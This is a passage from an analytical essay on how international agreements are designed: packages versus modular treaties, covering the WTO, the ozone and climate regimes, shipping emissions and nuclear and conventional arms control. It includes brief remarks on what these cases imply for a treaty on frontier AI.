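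The agreement adapted less well. Its product list soon became outdated, and the European Union charged duties on flat screens and multifunction printers until it lost a case in 2010. Participants did not agree on a longer list until 2015, nineteen years after the original. The modular form allowed them to update the agreement but gave them no incentive to do so quickly.

Other groups of members have had less success because they want their agreements to become part of WTO law, which requires the consent of all members. More than 120 members support an agreement to make foreign investment easier. At the ministerial conference in Yaoundé in March 2026, Türkiye dropped its objection, leaving India as the only opponent, IISD reported. The conference also ended without results on reform, agriculture, or extending the members' promise not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions, according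 to Kanth (2026) in *Trade*, an account for the Third World Network.

Members had renewed that promise since 1998, but it then expired, according to the World Economic Forum's *MC14 in Yaoundé* (2026). The United States responded by inviting partners to make the same promise outside the organisation, in USTR's *Press Release Regarding the WTO’s 14th Ministerial Conference*.

The 66 members behind a separate agreement on electronic commerce decided at Yaoundé to bring it into force among themselves for now. In October the United States criticised the head of the WTO for accepting the deposit of the text, and the European Union defended the decision, according to Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is 'overloaded'* (2026). Members are also discussing how to reform the WTO's decision-making. The WTO (2026) described a shift toward more substantive talks in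 October, but there was little prospect of agreement so far, according to Trade β Blog's *WTO REFORM* (2026).

### Leverage and hostages

Defenders of packages can point out that small states got more from these two bargains than they could have got from separate talks on each issue. A country with no navy and no mining company had nothing to offer in talks about straits or nodules, but it could ask for a share of the seabed because other countries wanted its consent to the whole treaty. Clothing exporters could likewise ask for an end to quotas because the rich countries wanted patent rules.

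Packages also get governments to accept duties they would otherwise refuse. Few developing countries would have signed a separate treaty on drug patents, and few European governments would have volunteered to cut farm subsidies. A minister can defend an unpopular duty at home by pointing to what the country received in return.

The record supports this defence only in part. In both bargains the weaker side's main gain came late or not at all. Naval powers could use the straits at once, but the promised income from the seabed has never arrived, and the 1994 agreement cut back the terms for it. Rich countries kept about half of the textile quotas until the final day of the ten-year period, 1 January 2005, but did remove them then. Small states gained leverage during the negotiations but lost much of it when they signed. A state negotiating a package on a new technology would do well to ask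 for benefits that begin on the same day as its duties.

Critics reply that a dispute over one chapter can hold up the rest. Industrial states stayed out of the convention for twelve years because they objected to its rules on seabed mining, and the quarrel over farm tariffs delayed agreement on customs procedures for years.

Splitting a package into separate agreements does not always stop one member from blocking a deal. In 2014 India blocked the finished customs agreement, by then a separate text, until it won assurances on its public food stocks. A single member can likewise keep the investment agreement out of WTO law, because both steps required every member's consent. Governments that have opposed narrow deals in principle also join them when the terms suit them. Trade β Blog's *Some thinking on WTO reform is not as joined up* (2026) notes that the group of African, Caribbean and Pacific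 countries has nothing good to say about agreements among only some members, yet two thirds of its members have joined the one on investment.

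## Ozone and climate change

Governments used the same legal form for ozone depletion and then for climate change, first agreeing a framework convention and then negotiating protocols with specific duties. Countries have stopped using nearly all the chemicals that the ozone treaties first set out to control, but global greenhouse gas emissions are far higher than in 1992, when the climate convention opened for signature.

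### A package inside a narrow treaty

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once the standard gases in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 chemists warned that these gases could destroy the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that blocks most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. The Vienna Convention, concluded in March 1985, committed governments only to research and exchanging information, because the countries that wanted limits could not agree with the European Community on what kind. Two months later British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning sharply each spring. The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, signed in September 1987, obliged industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by 1999 and freeze their use of halons, gases used to put out fires.

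The Montreal Protocol at first covered only eight chemicals, but its terms were a package. It allows no reservations, so a state that joins has to accept the limits together with all its other provisions.

The limits apply to a country's consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports, with each tonne weighted by how much ozone it destroys. Parties also had to stop buying the chemicals from countries outside the treaty, and from 1993 they could no longer deduct exports to non-members. Under this rule, a country that made 100 tonnes, imported 20 and exported 40 had a consumption of 80 if its customers were members and 120 if they were not. Exporters therefore had good reason to want their customers' governments to join.

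Developing countries that used little of the chemicals could delay the controls for ten years. China and India still stayed out, since a delay would not pay for new factories. In 1990 the parties agreed to set up a fund, financed by industrial countries, to cover the extra cost of switching. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. This matches the trades prescribed in bargaining models, where states that accept limits get markets and money in return. Because every element concerned the same gases, it was harder for a quarrel about something else to bring down the bargain.

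The protocol could take effect only after countries with two thirds of world consumption had ratified it, so early members would not have to act alone. It came into force on 1 January 1989, less than sixteen months after the signing, and every member of the United Nations has since joined.

### Adjustments and amendments

The parties can change the protocol in two ways. An adjustment changes the timetable for chemicals already on the list, or the weight given to each, and binds every party without fresh ratification. Article 2(9) of the *Montreal Protocol* lays down the procedure:

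1. Expert panels review the science and the available technology at least every four years.
2. The secretariat sends any proposal to all parties at least six months before the meeting that will consider it.
3. The parties try to reach consensus. If they fail, two thirds of those voting can decide, provided that this includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others.
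4. The United Nations, which keeps the treaty, notifies the parties. Six months later the change is law for all of them, including any that voted against it.

Adding a chemical or creating an institution such as the fund requires an amendment. Two thirds of the parties can adopt an amendment, but it binds only the states that ratify it, and only after enough states have done so.

At their Copenhagen meeting in November 1992, the parties used both procedures, adjustment and amendment. The United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook* gives 22 September 1993 as the date the adjustments took effect. The amendment took effect nine months later and did not bind China or India until they accepted it in 2003. In 1995 the parties adopted further adjustments in Vienna, which entered into force on 5 August 1996, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996). The table compares these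 changes with two later amendments, one to the ozone protocol and one to the climate protocol.

| Change | Adopted | In force | Months | Binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen adjustments (ozone) | November 1992 | September 1993 | 10 | All parties |
| Copenhagen Amendment (ozone) | November 1992 | June 1994 | 19 | Those that ratify |
| Vienna adjustments (ozone) | December 1995 | August 1996 | 8 | All parties |
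| Kigali Amendment (ozone) | October 2016 | January 2019 | 26 | Those that ratify |
| Doha Amendment (Kyoto) | December 2012 | December 2020 | 97 | Those that ratify |

The parties used adjustments to replace the required halving of CFCs with a complete phase-out by 2000, and then moved the deadline to 1996 for industrial countries. The treaty has therefore adapted better than almost any other environmental agreement.

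President Reagan's administration accepted this procedure only five years after it had objected to a similar power over the mining rules in the law of the sea treaty. The power in the ozone treaty was much narrower, covering only the pace of cuts in listed chemicals. Under the original voting rule, the states supporting a decision also had to account for at least half of the parties' consumption of the chemicals, which gave the largest users considerable influence. The double majority replaced that rule in the 1990s.

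Countries have phased out about 99 per cent of controlled ozone-depleting substances. In 2022 the scientists who advise the parties estimated that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over Antarctica. Recovery is slow because the gases remain in the air for decades.

Some countries have broken the rules. Russia admitted in 1995 that it could not meet its deadline, and stopped producing CFCs in 2000 after other countries paid to close the plants. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. Researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, the Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and emissions soon fell. Monitoring stations could detect the breach because the gas drifted past them. A secret AI training run leaves no trace as distinctive, so an AI treaty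 could not rely on this kind of check.

### Warming gases under the ozone treaty

Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced many CFCs, do not deplete the ozone layer because they contain no chlorine. But a tonne of the HFC most common in car air conditioners warms the climate more than a thousand times as much as a tonne of carbon dioxide. Although the CFC it replaced was several times worse, growing demand for cooling threatened to make HFCs a large source of warming.

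The climate regime already covered HFCs under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, but the protocol set no limits for developing countries, where use was growing fastest. It also let industrial countries meet part of their targets by paying for emission cuts elsewhere. Chemical plants in developing countries earned credits for destroying HFC-23, a waste gas from making a refrigerant that the ozone treaty was phasing out. The credits were worth far more than the destruction cost, so the plants gained by making more of the refrigerant. The European Union barred these credits from its carbon market in 2013.

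This was the only harmful spillover among the six pairs of regimes that Johnson and Urpelainen tested, and it took years to correct. From 2009, island states and the North American governments proposed controlling HFCs under the ozone treaty. India, China and others argued that the gases belonged in the climate talks, where developing countries had no binding limits. The parties agreed to add HFCs to the ozone treaty in Kigali in October 2016.

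The Kigali Amendment keeps the structure of the original bargain. Industrial countries began cutting HFC use in 2019, most developing countries were due to freeze theirs in 2024, and a smaller group that includes India has until 2028. All must cut their use by 80 to 85 per cent, the last of them by 2047. The same fund pays developing countries' extra costs, and from 2033 members may not trade HFCs with states that have not ratified. Scientists estimate that full compliance would avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. More than 160 parties have joined. Since HFCs are now on the list of controlled substances, the parties can speed up the schedule by adjustment.

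### Kyoto's targets

The 1992 climate convention committed countries to preventing dangerous interference with the climate and to reporting their emissions, but it set no binding limits. The Kyoto Protocol added binding limits on a broad range of emissions, with one ceiling per country for six gases from power stations, factories, farms and vehicles. The ceilings bound only 37 industrial countries and the European Community, which promised to bring their combined emissions about 5 per cent below the 1990 level in the years 2008 to 2012.

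President Clinton signed the Kyoto Protocol in 1998, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001. Carbon Brief's *What Trump's US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean* (2026) attributes US opposition mainly to the protocol's lack of emissions limits for large developing countries such as China and India.

Kyoto also had an entry threshold, but this one let a single country hold up the agreement. The protocol needed ratification by industrial countries that had produced at least 55 per cent of the group's carbon dioxide in 1990. The United States accounted for about 36 per cent and Russia for about 17, so the other countries could reach only 47 per cent. Once the United States refused to ratify, Russia could decide alone whether the protocol took effect. In May 2004 the European Union agreed terms for Russia's entry to the World Trade Organization, in a deal that linked trade to climate.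 Russia ratified Kyoto that autumn, and the protocol took effect in February 2005.

Canada gave notice in December 2011 that it would leave the Kyoto Protocol. Its emissions were far above its target, and it faced a large bill for credits. The withdrawal took effect about two weeks before the target period ended. Japan and Russia stayed in the protocol but refused new targets for 2013 to 2020. The Doha Amendment, which set the targets for those years, came into force on the last day of 2020.

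Every country that remained bound by its Kyoto target for 2008 to 2012 met it, some by buying emission credits. Russia and Ukraine did so easily because their industries had collapsed after 1990, so high compliance is a poor measure of Kyoto's effect.

### What Paris binds

The Paris Agreement of 2015 covers nearly every country but lets each choose its own target. A party must submit a climate plan every five years, report its emissions and take part in reviews, but it has no legal duty to achieve the target in its plan. President Obama's lawyers could therefore treat the agreement as needing no Senate vote, and it took effect in November 2016, less than eleven months after its adoption.

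Countries concluded the Paris Agreement and can raise their targets without reopening it, but its effect is much harder to establish. The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) measures each year how far countries' plans fall short. Its October 2026 summary, reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), puts global emissions in 2025 at 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, about the same as in 2024. Full implementation of countries' new plans would cut this by 11 to 15 per cent by 2035. Staying below 2°C would take a cut of 24 per cent, and the most ambitious path still open for returning to 1.5°C would take 45 per cent. Even if countries also carried out the pledges that depend on outside help, emissions in 2035 would be 6 billion tonnes above the 2°C path and 16 billion tonnes above the 1.5°C path.

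*World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (Al-Monitor, 2026) reports that the world is heading for 2.8°C of warming this century on current policies, and for 2.6°C even if governments deliver their pledges in full. Policies therefore fall short of pledges, which fall short of the agreed goal, as in the laboratory games that imitated the Paris Agreement.

Projected warming has fallen from the 3 to 3.5°C expected when governments adopted the Paris Agreement, according to *New climate pledges only slightly lower dangerous global warming projections*, an article on UNEP's 2025 report. Annual growth in emissions has also roughly halved since 2016. But solar and wind power became cheap over the same years, helped by national subsidies that began before the agreement, and nobody can say with confidence how much of the improvement the agreement caused.

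### The American exits

The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice. The first Trump administration gave notice in November 2019, as soon as the agreement allowed, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. President Biden rejoined on 19 February 2021, according to Harvard Law School. President Trump ordered a second withdrawal when he returned to office, and it took effect on 27 January 2026.

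By then Trump had also decided to leave the underlying convention. A memorandum of 7 January 2026, printed in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), lists 66 bodies to leave, including the 1992 convention and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science for governments. The United Nations' *United States of America* (2026), the formal notice of withdrawal, gives 27 February 2027 as the date of departure from the convention. No other state has announced that it wants to leave the convention.

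Leaving the UN climate convention is harder to reverse than leaving the Paris Agreement, because only a party to the convention can belong to Paris. A state that leaves the convention also leaves its protocols. Biden needed thirty days to bring the United States back into Paris in 2021, but a future president would first have to rejoin the convention, which the Senate approved by 92 votes to 0 in 1992. Lawyers who spoke to Carbon Brief think that vote probably still allows a president to rejoin, though no court has tested this. Joanna Depledge, a Cambridge researcher on climate negotiations, believes a new Senate vote would be needed. Under a framework convention with protocols, a single withdrawal can therefore remove a state from every module.

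The list of 66 does not include the ozone treaties. In the late 1980s some governments, notably Canada's, discussed a single "law of the atmosphere" modeled on the law of the sea. Under such a law, a government hostile to climate rules would have had to choose between tolerating them and abandoning the ozone rules as well. Supporters of packages would expect this to keep the government in, while critics would expect it to damage the ozone rules. The American exits from climate bodies suggest that the critics' fear is realistic, though nobody can know how a joint treaty would have affected those decisions.

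No other country has left the Paris Agreement. The United States normally supplies about 22 per cent of the core budget of the convention's secretariat, and Michael Bloomberg and other philanthropists promised to cover the shortfall. The United States sent no official delegation to the November 2026 climate conference in Turkey, which nearly 200 nations attended, but American governors and members of Congress came and promised that their country would return (Volcovici 2026, *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31*).

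The Paris regime has so far survived the American departure, but the other parties have not made up for it. Only about two thirds of countries have filed new plans. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025) estimated that the departure would by itself add about 0.1°C to projected warming. In a statement titled *COP31 Ends Chaotically as Rich Nations Torpedo Climate Finance*, the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, complained that the conference produced few meaningful commitments. Sue Biniaz, who helped to write the Paris Agreement as an American negotiator, told Carbon Brief that agreement could be harder without the United States, which had often acted as a broker.

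### Shipping, aviation and methane

The Kyoto Protocol left emissions from international ships and aircraft out of national targets and referred them to the UN agencies for each industry. Talks at those agencies produced agreements much closer to the modular form.

The International Maritime Organization (IMO) seemed the more promising of the two agencies. International shipping causes around 3 per cent of global emissions, and the IMO had been regulating pollution from ships for decades. It can amend its pollution rules by a two-thirds vote, and an amendment takes effect automatically unless enough states object, so the procedure is nearly as quick as an ozone adjustment. In April 2025 a majority approved the draft Net-Zero Framework, which would have set two limits on ships' emissions per unit of fuel energy, one stricter than the other, and tightened both over time. Ships that missed them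 would have paid into a fund to help developing countries adopt cleaner shipping.

The United States opposed this while remaining a member of the organisation. Its government threatened supporters with tariffs and visa restrictions, and in October 2025 the members postponed adoption for a year. They met again in London but did not vote on adoption. *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (Gao, 2026) reports that the meeting ended on 4 December 2026 with an outline for a new text, which members will negotiate in April 2027. Under that outline, the rules would take effect in 2029, two years later than first planned, and ships would have to start complying in 2030.

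The new version is also weaker. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) explains that it starts with a single curve and does not settle when a second would branch off or how steep either would be. Companies could also comply by investing in clean shipping projects that earn them a return, instead of paying into the fund. Most members, including the European Union, China and Brazil, had backed the original. The IMO's head, Arsenio Dominguez, defended the decision not to force a vote, arguing that a divided membership would struggle to write the detailed guidelines. Tuvalu's foreign minister has talked of taking the issue to other bodies, such as the International Court of Justice, which would be forum shopping by a weak state.

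In 2016 the International Civil Aviation Organization agreed on a scheme under which airlines buy credits to offset growth in emissions from international flights. Participation is voluntary until the end of 2026 and is due to become compulsory for most large aviation countries in 2027. When the pandemic grounded flights, the organisation quickly changed the baseline. This showed that the scheme could adapt, but it also meant that airlines had nothing to offset for 2021 to 2023.

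More than 150 countries have joined the Global Methane Pledge, which the United States and the European Union launched in 2021. Together they aim to cut methane emissions by 30 per cent between 2020 and 2030. The pledge is voluntary and assigns no country a share of the cut, and China, India and Russia have not joined. Methane emissions in 2025 were almost the same as in 2024, according to UNEP.

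### Better design or an easier problem

The simplest explanation for the contrast is that ozone was an easier problem. A small number of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, had about a quarter of the market. Most of the energy people use produces carbon dioxide, and limits on emissions threaten the income of states that export oil, gas and coal.

The costs of addressing the two problems also differed greatly. The United States government estimated in the late 1980s that the Montreal Protocol would bring the country benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly from cancer deaths avoided, at a cost of $21 billion. Cutting CFCs would still have brought benefits of about $1.4 trillion if no other country had followed, so the United States had good reason to act without a treaty. No large economy has had a comparable reason to cut carbon dioxide on its own.

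But the problem became easier to solve partly because of the rules. DuPont had largely stopped looking for substitutes in the early 1980s, when regulation seemed unlikely, and resumed the search as the negotiations revived. Once the protocol made a market for substitutes likely, several companies competed to supply it. The fund and the trade measures can also explain why poorer countries joined, which the American estimates cannot, since those countries faced immediate costs and put a lower monetary value on distant health benefits.

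HFCs allow a closer comparison because governments tried to control them under both designs. Kyoto covered them from 1997 but did not limit their use in developing countries. The ozone treaty added them in 2016, with a fund, trade measures and later deadlines for developing countries, which accepted binding cuts. This is the best evidence that design mattered, but it is limited because by 2016 companies already had alternatives to sell and the parties had almost thirty years of experience with one another.

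The Net-Zero Framework for shipping shared several of the ozone treaty's features, including a narrow subject, a fund, and a way to change rules without waiting for every parliament to approve. It still stalled, because a few governments, many of them oil producers, had much to lose, and the United States was willing to threaten those that voted for it. Cleaner fuels also still cost more than the oil that ships burn. The majority that wanted the framework did not use its votes to adopt it.

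The two explanations seem to account for different things, and neither is sufficient alone. The nature of the problem largely determines whether the states that matter will accept a binding limit. Design then affects how many others join and how fast the limit tightens. The Montreal Protocol's first controls were too weak to protect the ozone layer, but the parties could strengthen them within three years because they had agreed on a procedure for doing so. Frontier AI resembles CFCs in having few producers, but it is closer to fossil fuels in how much the leading states would lose from a limit, and its producers have no substitute to sell.

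## Nuclear and conventional arms control

Nuclear weapons, like frontier AI, have few producers, and all of them have much to lose from a limit. The United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, still accepted limits for more than half a century, mostly in separate treaties that each covered one kind of weapon or activity. At times they also tried to settle several issues together. Governments have since used separate agreements for landmines and other conventional weapons, where the recurring difficulty has been that one state can block the others.

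### Test bans

In October 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments in other countries could detect explosions in the air, in space or under water, but they could not always distinguish a small underground test from an earthquake. The United States therefore wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. By early 1963 it had reduced its demand to seven visits a year, but the Soviet Union offered two or three, and the talks had stalled.

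Britain and the United States had already proposed a way around the dispute in August 1962 with a draft treaty that left out underground tests and so needed no inspectors. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, accepted the idea in July 1963 but tied it to a non-aggression pact between NATO and the Soviet alliance. Western negotiators promised only to discuss the pact, Khrushchev dropped the condition, and the three governments finished the text of the Partial Test Ban Treaty in ten days.

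Radioactive fallout fell sharply after the treaty, although France and China, which did not join, tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively. The treaty did not slow the development of weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union carried out roughly twice as many tests after it as before, and all the later tests were underground. Fallout had been the public's main objection to testing, so governments felt less pressure to ban the remaining tests once it declined. The bargaining models predict something like this when negotiators settle the easier issue first. Still, the dispute over inspections had lasted almost five years, and there is little evidence that holding out for a full ban would have ended it.

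The treaty also proved hard to extend. Its preamble commits the three founders to seek an end to all tests, but any amendment needs the consent of each of them. When other parties called a conference in January 1991 to turn the treaty into a full ban, American and British opposition stopped them.

Between 1994 and 1996, governments negotiated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear test explosions. Despite its name, the treaty is a modular agreement, since it covers a single activity. India blocked the text in the Geneva negotiating body, which worked by consensus, so Australia took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3.

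Taking the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty to the UN General Assembly in 1996 got around India's veto of the text, but the treaty cannot enter into force until each of 44 named states with nuclear reactors has ratified it. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances needed ratification only by states that accounted for two thirds of world consumption, which many combinations of states could satisfy. If each of the 44 states had a 97 per cent chance of ratifying the test-ban treaty, independently of the others, the chance that all of them would ratify would be only about one in four. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

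The test ban treaty has therefore not entered into force, but it has been more successful in practice. Between 1998 and 2025 only North Korea openly tested nuclear weapons, and the treaty's monitoring stations, which governments built without waiting for it to enter into force, recorded all six explosions. The stations cannot resolve every suspected test. The United States accuses China of having resumed testing, and officials from the two countries discussed the accusation on the sidelines of other meetings in 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). The treaty provides for on-site inspections in such cases, but only once it is in force.

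### Untying the package after Reykjavik

In January 1985 the American and Soviet foreign ministers agreed to open talks on strategic (long-range) nuclear arms, intermediate-range missiles, and defence and space weapons. They said in a joint statement that all these questions would be "considered and resolved in their interrelationship". Soviet leaders were mainly worried about the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's research programme for shooting down missiles, partly from space.

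Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev, the new Soviet leader, met at Reykjavik in October 1986. They came close to agreeing to halve their strategic arms and to remove all intermediate missiles from Europe. Gorbachev made both deals depend on confining the American missile defence programme to laboratories for ten years. Reagan refused, and according to both sides' notes of the last session, the meeting broke up over that restriction. As in the bargaining models, adding a third issue prevented two deals that both sides wanted.

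Over the winter several people in Moscow argued against the package. The physicist Andrei Sakharov, newly back from internal exile, said publicly that the American defences would never work well enough to justify holding up cuts in missiles. Alexander Yakovlev, one of Gorbachev's closest advisers, wrote in a memorandum in February 1987 that the package was limiting Moscow's own options. On 28 February Gorbachev proposed a separate agreement on the missiles in Europe, which he wanted "singled out from the package of issues".

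Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty on 8 December 1987. It banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 of them while inspectors from the other side watched.

Linkage probably helped to produce the terms, although the episode is usually told as a victory for narrow agreements. Separate talks on these missiles had failed between 1981 and 1983. Moscow had long insisted on counting British and French missiles against the American total, but it dropped this demand at Reykjavik, where it hoped to gain something larger in return. The narrow treaty then relied on concessions made in the broad negotiation.

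Negotiating intermediate-range missiles separately did not prevent agreement on other subjects. In September 1989 the Soviet Union stopped making a strategic arms treaty conditional on the American missile defence programme, and in 1991 the two countries signed START I, which limited each to 6,000 warheads under the treaty's counting rules. Moscow kept a looser link between the two issues. It declared in June 1991 that it might leave START I if the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, the 1972 agreement that allowed each country almost no defences against long-range missiles.

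The INF Treaty easily met the criteria of conclusion and effect but did badly on adaptation. It bound two countries, while others, especially China, were free to build the same missiles. In 2007 the United States and Russia invited other countries to join the ban, but none did.

### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is a small package. States without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and accept inspections of their civilian nuclear sites. In return, Article IV protects their access to civilian nuclear technology, and Article VI obliges the parties to pursue negotiations on disarmament in good faith. Around 190 states have joined. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, but only nine have it today. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it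 was leaving.

Governments have used the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as leverage for other agreements. The treaty originally ran for 25 years. When the parties extended it indefinitely in 1995, they also committed to finishing negotiations on a comprehensive test ban by 1996. Negotiators met that deadline, but the test ban has never come into force. The extension lasted anyway, because the states that had accepted it in exchange for the test ban could not reverse it.

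When the Soviet Union broke up, thousands of its warheads were on Ukrainian soil. Russia refused to let START I take effect until Ukraine had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons, which it did in December 1994. In exchange, Russia, Britain and the United States gave assurances that they would respect Ukraine's borders. Russia broke its assurance in 2014 and again in 2022, years after Ukraine had given up the warheads. A linked deal gives poor protection to a party that has to take an irreversible step first.

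The weak part of the Non-Proliferation Treaty's main bargain is the nuclear powers' commitment to pursue disarmament. The American and Russian stockpiles are far below their Cold War peaks, but each country still has more than 5,000 warheads, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). China has more than 600 and is adding to them. Other governments, impatient with slow progress on disarmament, concluded a separate treaty in 2017 that bans nuclear weapons outright, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conferences in 2015 and 2022 failed to agree on a final document.

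In theory, states without nuclear weapons could respond to the nuclear powers' failure to disarm by suspending their own promise not to build them. Few would gain by it, since a country that started building nuclear weapons would give its neighbours a reason to do the same. Most members mainly value each other's restraint, which does not depend on American or Russian disarmament. That makes the Non-Proliferation Treaty durable, but it also means that linking the two promises does little to enforce Article VI. The United States has also undertaken to defend some members, such as Germany and Japan, which gives them another reason to keep their promise.

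The civilian half of the bargain is under strain as well. The same technology that enriches uranium for a power station can enrich it for a bomb, so Article IV helps countries get closer to the capability the treaty is meant to deny them. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, some of which international inspectors had been visiting, and Iran suspended cooperation with the inspectors.

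### Five treaties lost one by one

The other agreements between Washington and Moscow have broken down over the past 25 years. The table also includes two treaties with European members.

| Treaty | What it covered | How it ended | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABM (1972) | Defences against long-range missiles | United States left, June 2002 | Russia abandoned START II, a further cut in strategic arms that had not yet taken effect |
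| INF (1987) | Ground-launched missiles, 500 to 5,500 km | United States left, August 2019, accusing Russia of building a banned missile | Russia also stopped observing the treaty |
| Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (1990) | Tanks, artillery and combat aircraft | Russia left, November 2023, after suspending its part in 2007 | NATO members suspended theirs |
| Open Skies (1992) | Unarmed observation flights over members' territory | United States left, November 2020 | Russia left in December 2021; most other members stayed |
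| New START (2010) | 1,550 deployed strategic warheads on each side | Expired, February 2026 | No successor |

For a long time, keeping arms control treaties separate limited the damage when one of them ended. Russia had declared that it might leave START I if the United States left the ABM Treaty, but it stayed after the American exit in 2002, and START I remained in force until it expired in 2009. Three weeks before the ABM exit took effect, the two presidents also signed a short treaty on further warhead cuts. In February 2021, eighteen months after the INF Treaty ended, Washington and Moscow extended New START by five years. If one treaty had covered both missile defence and strategic arms, the American exit would have ended limits that both governments chose to keep.

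Critics can answer that each agreement was easy to abandon. The ABM Treaty required only six months' notice, and the immediate consequence of leaving it was the loss of START II. A package seems unlikely to have kept the United States in the treaty in 2002, because the threat of losing one agreement deters a government from breaking another only if it values the first. President George W. Bush wanted missile defences and cared little for formal limits on warheads. He had offered to cut the American arsenal without a written treaty, but Moscow wanted one.

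The American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty also caused problems later. In 2018 President Putin presented several new weapons designed to get past missile defences and cited the withdrawal as the reason for them. New START covered some of these weapons but not others, such as a nuclear-powered torpedo. Separate treaties had each covered a type of weapon, and some of the new weapons belonged to none of those types.

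Although the treaties were legally separate, they all depended on relations between the same two governments, so a breakdown in those relations could threaten all of them. Governments also linked arms control to other disputes. The Arms Control Association reports that Washington broke off strategic stability talks with Moscow after the invasion of Ukraine, and that China did not continue its 2023 arms control talks with the United States because of American arms transfers to Taiwan.

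### What limits the arsenals now

New START failed in stages before it expired. On-site inspections stopped when the pandemic began in 2020 and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, but both Russia and the United States said they would stay within the treaty's limits. The treaty allowed only one extension, which the two sides had already used.

Shortly before New START expired, Russia offered to keep observing its main limits if the United States did too. The podcast *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions reports of an informal understanding that neither side would do anything drastic for six months while they discussed a new deal. When the six months were up, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) that Washington had turned down Russia's offer because it wanted a better agreement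 that included China, and that no dialogue was under way.

Since then no treaty has capped the number of nuclear weapons that either country may deploy. Older agreements still bar testing nuclear weapons in the air or placing them in orbit. When Russia suspended New START, it promised to keep observing a 1988 agreement to notify the United States before launching long-range ballistic missiles. The other limits are practical, such as money, factory capacity and each side's wish not to provoke the other. Both countries could load stored warheads onto existing missiles, which would be much quicker than building new weapons.

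A replacement would take a long time to negotiate. Dmitry Peskov, the Kremlin's spokesman, said in September that the talks should have begun "yesterday" because the subject needs long expert negotiations (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). The wish to include China makes the talks harder. AP points out that China has less reason to accept limits while its arsenal is so much smaller. According to the Arms Control Association, President Trump said that China had asked whether the United States would cut 2,000 weapons in return for a halt.

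Trump, Putin and President Xi of China met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, and that Putin said the declaration would not force countries to comply. Because the United States has held out for a broader agreement, it has no agreement so far. It might still get one, and the American argument for waiting is that a bilateral treaty would do nothing about China's growing arsenal.

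### A convention with optional protocols

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, adopted in 1980, comes closer than any of these treaties to a deliberately modular design. The convention contains general provisions, and its protocols contain the rules on particular weapons. A state that joins must accept at least two protocols and can decline the rest. The five current protocols cover weapons that leave fragments X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after wars. By long practice, the parties decide by consensus.

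The design has worked when no powerful state badly wanted the weapon. In 1995 the parties banned lasers made to blind people permanently, in a protocol that took about a year to negotiate. It is one of the few cases in which governments banned a weapon before any army had used it widely.

Mines were harder, because armies with long borders relied on them. In 1996 the parties tightened the protocol on mines but did not ban them. Canada's foreign minister then invited governments to return to Ottawa within 14 months to sign a complete ban, bypassing the consensus rule. Global Rift describes a coalition of small and middle powers, working with campaign groups, that deliberately went around the UN's disarmament bodies. In December 1997, 122 countries signed the treaty, which took effect in March 1999, faster than any earlier multilateral arms treaty.

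The same thing happened with cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. When the convention's parties would not agree in 2006 to negotiate a ban, Norway started a separate process that produced a treaty in 2008. The mine-clearance charity MAG describes the landmine treaty as the inspiration for the 2008 treaty. In 2011 the United States and others tried to add a weaker protocol on cluster munitions to the original convention. About 50 states, many of them members of the new treaty, used the convention's consensus rule to block the protocol because it would have legitimised weapons they had just banned.

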